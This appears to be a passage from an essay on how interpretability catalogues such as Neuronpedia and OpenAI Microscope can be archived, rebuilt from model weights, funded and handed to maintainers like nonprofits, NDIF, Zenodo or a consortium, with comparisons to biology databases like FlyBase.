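Web archiving works badly for interactive catalogues. Their pages often load nearly empty, and then a script in the reader's browser requests the data for one entry. The archive holds only the responses to requests made during the capture, so a reader who opens the archived page and chooses another neuron triggers a request for data the archive doesn't have. Search boxes fail too, because a crawler can't try every query. An archive can't save live inference, because the model runs on the catalogue's server and never reaches the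 browser.

Spending ten seconds on each of the 307,200 neuron pages in OpenAI's GPT-2 viewer would take 853 hours. A script that downloaded the records directly would be much faster, but someone would have to run it before the viewer closed. An archive is still worth searching for the underlying data files and old exports, which may have survived even if the pages that displayed them do not work.

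Volunteers can also copy a catalogue before it closes, as many did with US government data. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab copied 311,000 datasets from Data.gov, the government's data catalogue, between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the lab's *Public Data Project*. The lab started early enough to have copies from before most of the removals in 2025. The Data Rescue Project, a volunteer group formed in 2025, was more selective. Its *A Year in Data Rescue* reports that the group saved more than 2,500 datasets from over 90 agencies, with the help of more than 900 volunteers.

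That is fewer than three datasets per volunteer, partly because the volunteers also write descriptions of what they save. Frank Donnelly, a university librarian who volunteers, says in beSpacific's *The race to save US government datasets before they’re deleted* that downloading a file without a description is "not really preserving it". SEDAC's staff saw that well-meaning people had put copies of federal data in various places online and listed the locations in shared documents. De Sherbinin thought that future users would struggle to find anything that way.

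The number of datasets lost is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* traces a widely repeated figure of 3,000 to Data.gov's counter, which rises and falls by thousands when agencies reorganise their websites. The federation counted 28 data products that the government had stopped producing by July 2026. Its count excludes old files that the government has taken offline, so it leaves out many pages and files that volunteers would include. Most of the data removed in the administration's first days came back.

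Copying preserves past data but doesn't continue the collection. Outsiders can sometimes continue it as well. The government withdrew a large set of maps of the country's infrastructure that emergency planners used. *SciopStories for WDPD2026* (Henrik, 2026) lists a volunteer copy, and two outside groups have since been able to revive the maps because the underlying information was public. No one outside government could do the same for a database of misconduct by federal law-enforcement officers, because it drew on the agencies' internal records.

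The nonprofit Climate Central also revived a federal record of billion-dollar weather disasters, but it hired the researcher who had run it for the government. The restoration test rules out help from the original team, so the record would not have passed. Most interpretability catalogues could not expect 900 volunteers, but a single researcher could save a 5-gigabyte file of labels if the maintainer had published one.

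### What could be rebuilt for one neuron

If a catalogue of a public model is lost, anyone with the model's weights can also recompute many of its entries. For example, a website might vanish before anyone copied its entry for neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, the car detector. That entry might have contained pictures like Microscope's, a machine-written label, a researcher's own label and some discussion.

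| Part of the entry | What a rebuilder needs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the wheel and window neurons | Original weights | Exact |
| Activation for one photograph | Weights, photograph, and cropping and scaling steps | Exact, apart from rounding |
| Photographs that activate it most | The same, for the whole collection | Same list, apart from near ties |
| Artificial picture | Weights, random starting image, settings and old software | Similar, rarely identical |
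| Machine-written label | The same labelling model, prompt and examples | Similar meaning, different words |
| Researcher's label and reasons | A saved copy | Gone |
| Discussion and corrections | A saved copy | Gone |
| Old web address | Cooperation from the domain's owner | Dead link |

A program can read the connections exactly, because they are stored as numbers in the weights file. Computing activations involves many additions, which different processors may do in a different order. This changes the last few digits and could swap the ranking of two photographs with almost equal scores. Different cropping or scaling matters far more, because the neuron's input is then a different picture.

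Ranking the photographs requires the original collection. If it was ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs, one processor handling 1,000 a second could rank them for every neuron in the network in about 22 minutes, for little more than a dollar at the earlier price. But collections change, as when ImageNet's maintainers released a version with blurred faces in 2021. A neuron that responds to faces could have a different list of top photographs in that version.

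The artificial picture is harder to reproduce, even from the same random starting image, because small differences can grow over hundreds of adjustments. An exact match would also require an old computing environment that can run Lucid.

A new researcher would probably label this neuron "car detector" again. For a more ambiguous neuron, the new label might differ, and nobody could tell whether the first researcher had made a mistake or the second had missed something. The discussion might have settled the question.

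If an address in an old paper spells out the network, layer and neuron number, a reader can still work out which neuron the author meant and look it up elsewhere after the address stops working. When the address ends in an arbitrary code, the reader can't identify the neuron from the address unless the maintainer published a list of what the codes stood for.

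## Choosing who should maintain interpretability catalogues

Exports and readable addresses make a catalogue easier to hand over, but somebody still has to take it. For an interpretability catalogue, the candidates are the AI company that made it, a nonprofit such as Decode Research (which runs Neuronpedia), a publicly funded facility, a general host such as Hugging Face or Zenodo, and a consortium of laboratories and funders. None is good at the whole job. OpenAI had the money and the models to keep extending Microscope but stopped. The volunteers who rebuilt browsers for InceptionV1 clearly care about the work but have little time.

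### Five candidates and four questions

The table compares types of maintainer on four questions. Will the maintainer still have a reason to do the work when researchers have moved on to another method? Will its money outlast a single grant? Can it run the model that the entries describe? Who takes over if it stops? The answers are rough, and a particular organisation may do better or worse than its type.

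| Candidate | Reason to continue | Lasting money | Access to the model | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Weak once its own research moves on | Plenty, but rarely promised | Full, including closed models | Usually nobody |
| Nonprofit | Strong while researchers use the catalogue | Short grants and gifts | Open models | Anyone able to run its open code |
| Public facility | Strong if its mission covers old models | Fixed-term awards | Open models | Another institution, if the agency agrees |
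| General host | Strong, since it doesn't favour any method | Broad, but outside the field's control | Only the files people upload | A copy with another host |
| Consortium | Depends on its members agreeing | Several payers | Possibly members' closed models | The remaining members |

AI companies have begun to hand the display of their catalogues to a nonprofit, Decode Research, whose Neuronpedia home page lists releases from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba. This brings a company's work to more researchers and moves the upkeep away from a firm whose interests may change, but the nonprofit can also end up having to find the money. Decode Research asked for donations on Manifund to compute the 40 million pages for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of features for its Gemma models. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had suggested the request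 and expected to fund at least part of it. Lin, who wrote the request, left out details at first in case Google did not want them known, and added them when another donor asked for more openness. A maintainer that depends on a company for its material has some reason to be cautious about what it publishes.

A company could instead pay for upkeep when it hands over the files. If a frozen record costs $5,000 a year, ten years would cost $50,000, less than half of what FlyBase's grant provided for one post in 2024.

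### Neuronpedia's money and people

When Lin launched Neuronpedia in 2023, he told users that it had no revenue model and that he was paying for the servers himself. Austin Chen of Manifund gave him $2,500 for work he had already done, which Chen estimated would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. Lin also received another grant, apparently of $25,000. Together the two grants would have covered less than six weeks of the $250,000 yearly budget he later drew up. By 9 February 2024 he had spent all his grants and was paying the bills himself again.

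The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI risk, then paid for a year. Later in 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommended that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, give Decode Research $133,000. At Lin's budget, this would last a little over six months. Decode Research does not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), but that is weak evidence that it lost support, because the list is incomplete and does not show who applied.

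Neuronpedia's home page in late 2026 still lists Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and a fund called AISTOF as supporters. It doesn't show the amounts or end dates of their funding, so an outsider can't tell how long the money will last.

Having several funders is safer than having one, but Neuronpedia's are less independent than they look. In the 2024 round that supported Decode Research, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $90,000 of Tallinn's money for Manifund, so two of Neuronpedia's sources of income shared a donor. Most of its charitable funders also want to reduce risks from AI, so several might leave at about the same time if they came to think that interpretability wasn't helping. Anthropic has a separate reason to stay because it publishes its own tools through the site, but it would lose that reason if it built its own site.

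The team is small as well. The request for Gemma Scope named Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges and Lin. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, a funder regretted the departure of Tigges, the main member with a research background, and welcomed the interest of another researcher, David Chanin. Chanin's name is now on five of the feature collections on Neuronpedia's home page, so the team seems to have replaced some of the research expertise it lost. It has not had to replace Lin, who created the site and still writes its announcements.

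Anyone who took over from Lin would have the code and data he open-sourced in 2025. *Decode*, the donation page for Neuronpedia and its related tools, lists Ashgro, a US charity, as the project's host. Ashgro could keep receiving money for a new team, but it could not by itself supply an engineer who understands the software. In March 2025, Lin expected his own team to keep doing most of the work on new collaborations in the near term, because the code would be hard to extend for people who did not know it well.

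Neuronpedia was active in 2026. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, published seven posts between January and mid-October, most of them about new methods or tools. An August post introduced a program that runs all of Neuronpedia's live services. Lin explains in *Introducing* (2026) that the program gives researchers the same 34 places to read or change a model's activations, whether the model is GPT-2 or Gemma 4. His team expects to keep maintaining the program because Neuronpedia relies on it.

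This should help old entries too. If one program runs every model, an engineer who repairs it for Gemma 4 will usually have repaired it for GPT-2 as well. Old catalogues would then be maintained mainly as a by-product of work on new ones. This takes little extra work, but it wouldn't protect the GPT-2 entries if Neuronpedia moved to software that doesn't support that model.

### A public facility: the National Deep Inference Fabric

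The nearest public equivalent is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service that a team at Northeastern University in Boston runs with money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Researchers send it code that inspects or changes the activations of a large open model, and NDIF runs the code. NDIF does not offer a browsable catalogue of features, but readers could use it to check the entries in someone else's.

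That help matters most for big models. The largest in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Holding them in memory would need at least eleven graphics processors with 80 gigabytes apiece. Running eleven processors all year at $3 an hour each would cost about $289,000, more than the earlier estimate for running the whole of Neuronpedia. NDIF avoids some of this cost by sharing its machines between researchers and loading models on demand. Its list also includes an older language model, GPT-J, from 2021.

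NSF announced $9 million for NDIF, or $2.25 million a year over four years, slightly more than FlyBase's main grant in 2024. HigherGov's record of the award, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows that it runs from May 2024 to 30 April 2028. NSF had committed $1,609,400 at the start and $6,191,643 by August 2025, when the record last changed, leaving about $2.8 million of the announced sum still to come. As of December 2026, NDIF has less than 17 months left on its current award, and NSF doesn't appear to have announced a renewal.

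NSF let TAIR's grant run out, but it has been more generous to shared AI computing. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives US researchers access to computers, data and models, began as a two-year pilot in January 2024. Government Executive (2026) reported in September that NSF was making it permanent and had set up an operations centre for it. In *NAIRR at 2 years*, NSF promises to make shared AI research infrastructure "a durable public asset" and features NDIF among the projects using NAIRR's resources. NSF has also funded the National Science Data Fabric, led by the University of Tennessee, to turn a pilot into a national service.

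These decisions make a renewal more plausible but don't guarantee one. A permanent NAIRR could give NDIF computing time for years without funding the staff to run it. Besides five academics, NDIF lists three software engineers and an outreach manager, whose salaries will need funding after April 2028.

The award also goes to a single university, and no subawards are planned, according to HigherGov. NDIF therefore can't lose a partner's subaward as FlyBase did, but a dispute between Northeastern and the government could stop the whole project. The computers would still exist, because the University of Illinois runs them. NDIF's software library is open and also runs on a researcher's own machine, so checks on small models could continue without NDIF. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, most university laboratories would have to find another facility.

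### General hosts and consortia

Hugging Face and Zenodo can store files about sparse autoencoders without judging whether the research is promising. This makes them better long-term homes for an unfashionable catalogue than any organisation that has to justify each project to its funders. Zenodo has the steadier backing because its operator, CERN, is an intergovernmental laboratory funded by its member states. Hugging Face is a company, so a maintainer should not leave the only copy there.

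A host such as Zenodo stores whatever people upload, including mistakes. Its staff won't notice that a neuron's number refers to the wrong version of InceptionV1, or that a label describes the examples badly. A host can therefore take over storage from a nonprofit, but someone who understands the field has to prepare the files first.

Interpretability has no standing consortium comparable to the Alliance of Genome Resources, but its laboratories do work together. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes a joint project by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode Research, the start-up Goodfire and the nonprofit EleutherAI. Four teams divided the work of building and comparing eleven designs of transcoder. Transcoders are related to sparse autoencoders and approximate part of a model's computation. Lin judged that the work would have been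 slower and burdensome for one team alone.

The same five organisations could afford to maintain a catalogue. If they split Neuronpedia's estimated costs equally, each would pay $43,000 to $48,000 a year. If one left, the other four would each pay $54,000 to $60,000, an unwelcome but manageable increase. Unlike the joint project, however, upkeep would not give every member a result to publish. A laboratory that stopped paying could still use the open catalogue, so the consortium would face the same free-rider problem as FlyBase. Members would probably need to make written commitments for several years and give notice before leaving.

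### Should old catalogues expire?

Permanent maintenance may be the wrong goal for an interpretability catalogue. Neuronpedia's founders wrote in 2024 that the site does well if it keeps making itself obsolete. They expected some of its tools to be useful only until researchers had settled a particular question, and they were willing to drop tools that didn't help. They have followed this policy, closing the site's neuron-naming game in early 2024. Recent additions include "natural language autoencoders", which translate a model's internal activity into text.

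Methods in this field change quickly. One of the collections on Neuronpedia accompanies AxBench, a Stanford study. According to its title, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering models (changing what they do by altering their activations). If a better method replaces these features, most readers will have no reason to look them up. Old labels can also mislead people who take them for current knowledge. And an engineer who repairs a page nobody opens has less time for the tools researchers need now, which is a serious loss for a team as small as Neuronpedia's.

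This is a good argument for no longer updating old catalogues, but a much weaker one for deleting them. Papers rely on particular entries, and other researchers may not check those entries until years later. For example, four years passed between OpenAI's work on curve neurons and the 2024 study that filled some of its gaps. If sparse autoencoders do turn out to be a dead end, anyone who wants to know why will have to examine the features that earlier researchers found convincing.

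Whether a frozen copy is enough depends on the claim being checked. For example, feature 1,026 of a GPT-2 autoencoder still has a working page on Neuronpedia in 2026, with labels from two language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it as phrases that introduce or emphasise a point, while GPT-4o mini's label is narrower and centres on the word "namely". A frozen copy with both labels and the example passages would show a reader what each label was based on. To find out which is more accurate, the reader has to run GPT-2 on new sentences, some with "namely" and some with other ways of introducing a point. A frozen website can't run that test, but a reader with the weights of GPT-2 and the autoencoder can run it on an ordinary computer.

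Stored activations can be wrong. When Lin compared his new program with other interpretability software on more than 50 models, he found several incorrect outputs in the other software and helped to correct them. A catalogue that used faulty software would keep the wrong numbers after its maintainer froze it, and readers would have to recompute them to notice. The frozen copy also needs a place for corrections, and a dated list beside the original files would be enough, as long as somebody has permission to add to it.

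A frozen copy of a catalogue is usually enough if it comes with the weights and settings and the reader can afford to run the model. If nobody has run a new test on an old catalogue for a year, its maintainer could reasonably switch off live inference and stop updating the labels. The record itself costs so little to keep that there is rarely a good reason to delete it.

### How far the comparison with biology goes

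Lin wrote that biologists' shared databases of genes, proteins and diseases had inspired Neuronpedia. Free riders and departing staff threaten both kinds of catalogue, and the funders of both prefer new work. For example, Gemma Scope's feature pages got their own grant, but a donor is less likely to pay for checking that GPT-2's pages still work.

The biggest difference is that geneticists keep studying the same species of fruit fly, while AI companies replace their models. Geneticists have studied the gene *white* since 1910, and a curator who reads a new paper about it in 2026 adds to an entry that earlier curators began, which becomes more valuable as findings accumulate. A feature of GPT-2 is specific to one autoencoder for one model. A new model's features need a new catalogue, and very little of the old one carries over.

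FlyBase therefore needs steady funding for one collection with no planned end, while interpretability needs an organisation that can look after a series of collections, each active for a few years and then quiet. How long that organisation lasts matters more than how long any one catalogue stays useful. Maintainers of an interpretability catalogue can also plan from the start for the end of its active period. FlyBase's maintainers can't, because they have no reason to expect biologists to stop studying flies.

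Computed entries are also easier to replace than curated ones, as long as the model is public. If a company keeps its model closed, outside researchers who doubt an entry can't inspect the model to check it, as a biologist who doubts an entry in FlyBase can by breeding fruit flies.

Interpretability catalogues also have a smaller market. NDIF claims on its website to have users at more than 100 universities and laboratories, a small fraction of FlyBase's users. Neuronpedia would need about 70 subscribers paying the average price that TAIR charged institutions in 2015 to cover its costs. That seems unlikely because the field is young and users can copy the open data.

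The fruit fly became a standard organism partly because so many biologists chose to work on it and share their tools. Interpretability researchers have to some extent done the same with GPT-2, which is still on Neuronpedia seven years after its release. They could deliberately choose a few reference models, keep the weights and software working, and pay experts to correct the entries, so that findings accumulate as they do in FlyBase.

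This would help only if the reference models resemble the ones people care about. Biologists have reason to expect some findings in flies to carry over to humans, because both inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor. GPT-2 and the strongest models of 2026 share a general design and were trained on similar kinds of text, but GPT-2 can't do most of what makes the newer models useful or dangerous. A reference collection would need a more capable model every few years, and researchers would need to study the old and new models together for a while to check which findings hold in both.

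### Three cases

A general archive is the best place to keep pictures of the neurons in an old open vision model such as InceptionV1. No active organisation has much reason to run a website for them. Neuronpedia lists no image classifiers, and the only image model on NDIF's list generates images rather than classifying them. An archive can store the files without working on the model, and the files are small. One artificial picture and ten photographs for each of about 10,000 neurons would take up 5.5 gigabytes, assuming 50 kilobytes per image, which is well within the limit for a free Zenodo record. The model's weights would add less than 30 megabytes. If the archive closed, anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere, provided the licence allowed it.

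Somebody would have to prepare that deposit and settle the rights to the photographs. Two weeks of this work would cost about $5,100 at FlyBase's cost per staff position. The work would suit a small grant, perhaps to one of the people who have already rebuilt the browser. OpenAI could reduce the work by depositing Microscope's original pictures, if it still has them.

Sparse autoencoder features of a current open-weight language model, such as Qwen 3.6 27B, need active maintenance because researchers are still testing and relabelling them. A nonprofit that works closely with its users is the best maintainer while the model is in use, but funding is its weak point. The company that made the model or the features benefits from outside scrutiny and could reasonably pay part of the cost, and a consortium could share the rest. A model this size is easy to access, because its 27 billion weights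 take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one large processor that rents for a few dollars an hour. NDIF could provide access to much larger models for as long as its award lasts.

If the nonprofit also deposits each release with a general host and then closes suddenly, researchers would lose the live service and the team's help but still have the deposited releases. The nonprofit should say from the beginning when it expects to freeze the catalogue. Two years after the model's developer releases a replacement might be a sensible default, with an extension if many researchers still use the old model.

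Catalogue entries about the features of a closed commercial model, such as Claude 3 Sonnet, are the hardest to find a maintainer for. The company has money and sole access to the model, but little reason to support entries about a product it has withdrawn. NDIF works only with open models. Neuronpedia lists neither Claude nor Gemini, although Anthropic publishes some of its methods there. One of these methods, the Jacobian Lens, runs on the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash, so outsiders can test the method, but these tests don't check claims about Claude.

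The work would have to be split between an independent archive and the company. The archive can hold a complete copy of the public entries, which would also let readers see whether the company had later changed any of them. The company would keep the model and autoencoder weights and run new passages on request, returning only the feature's activations. It might limit the number of requests to control the cost and to make it harder for a competitor to copy the autoencoder. It could also publish a checksum for each weights file when it releases the catalogue. An auditor who later gained access could then confirm that the files were the same, though other readers would still have to trust that the company had used them to answer their requests.

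This arrangement would end if the company failed or changed its policy. The company could guard against that by placing sealed copies of the weights with a trusted outside body, but each extra copy gives thieves another target, and companies are unlikely to accept that risk for a catalogue alone. Answering test requests would be far less risky, and a consortium could set common rules so that the most open company did not bear all the expense.
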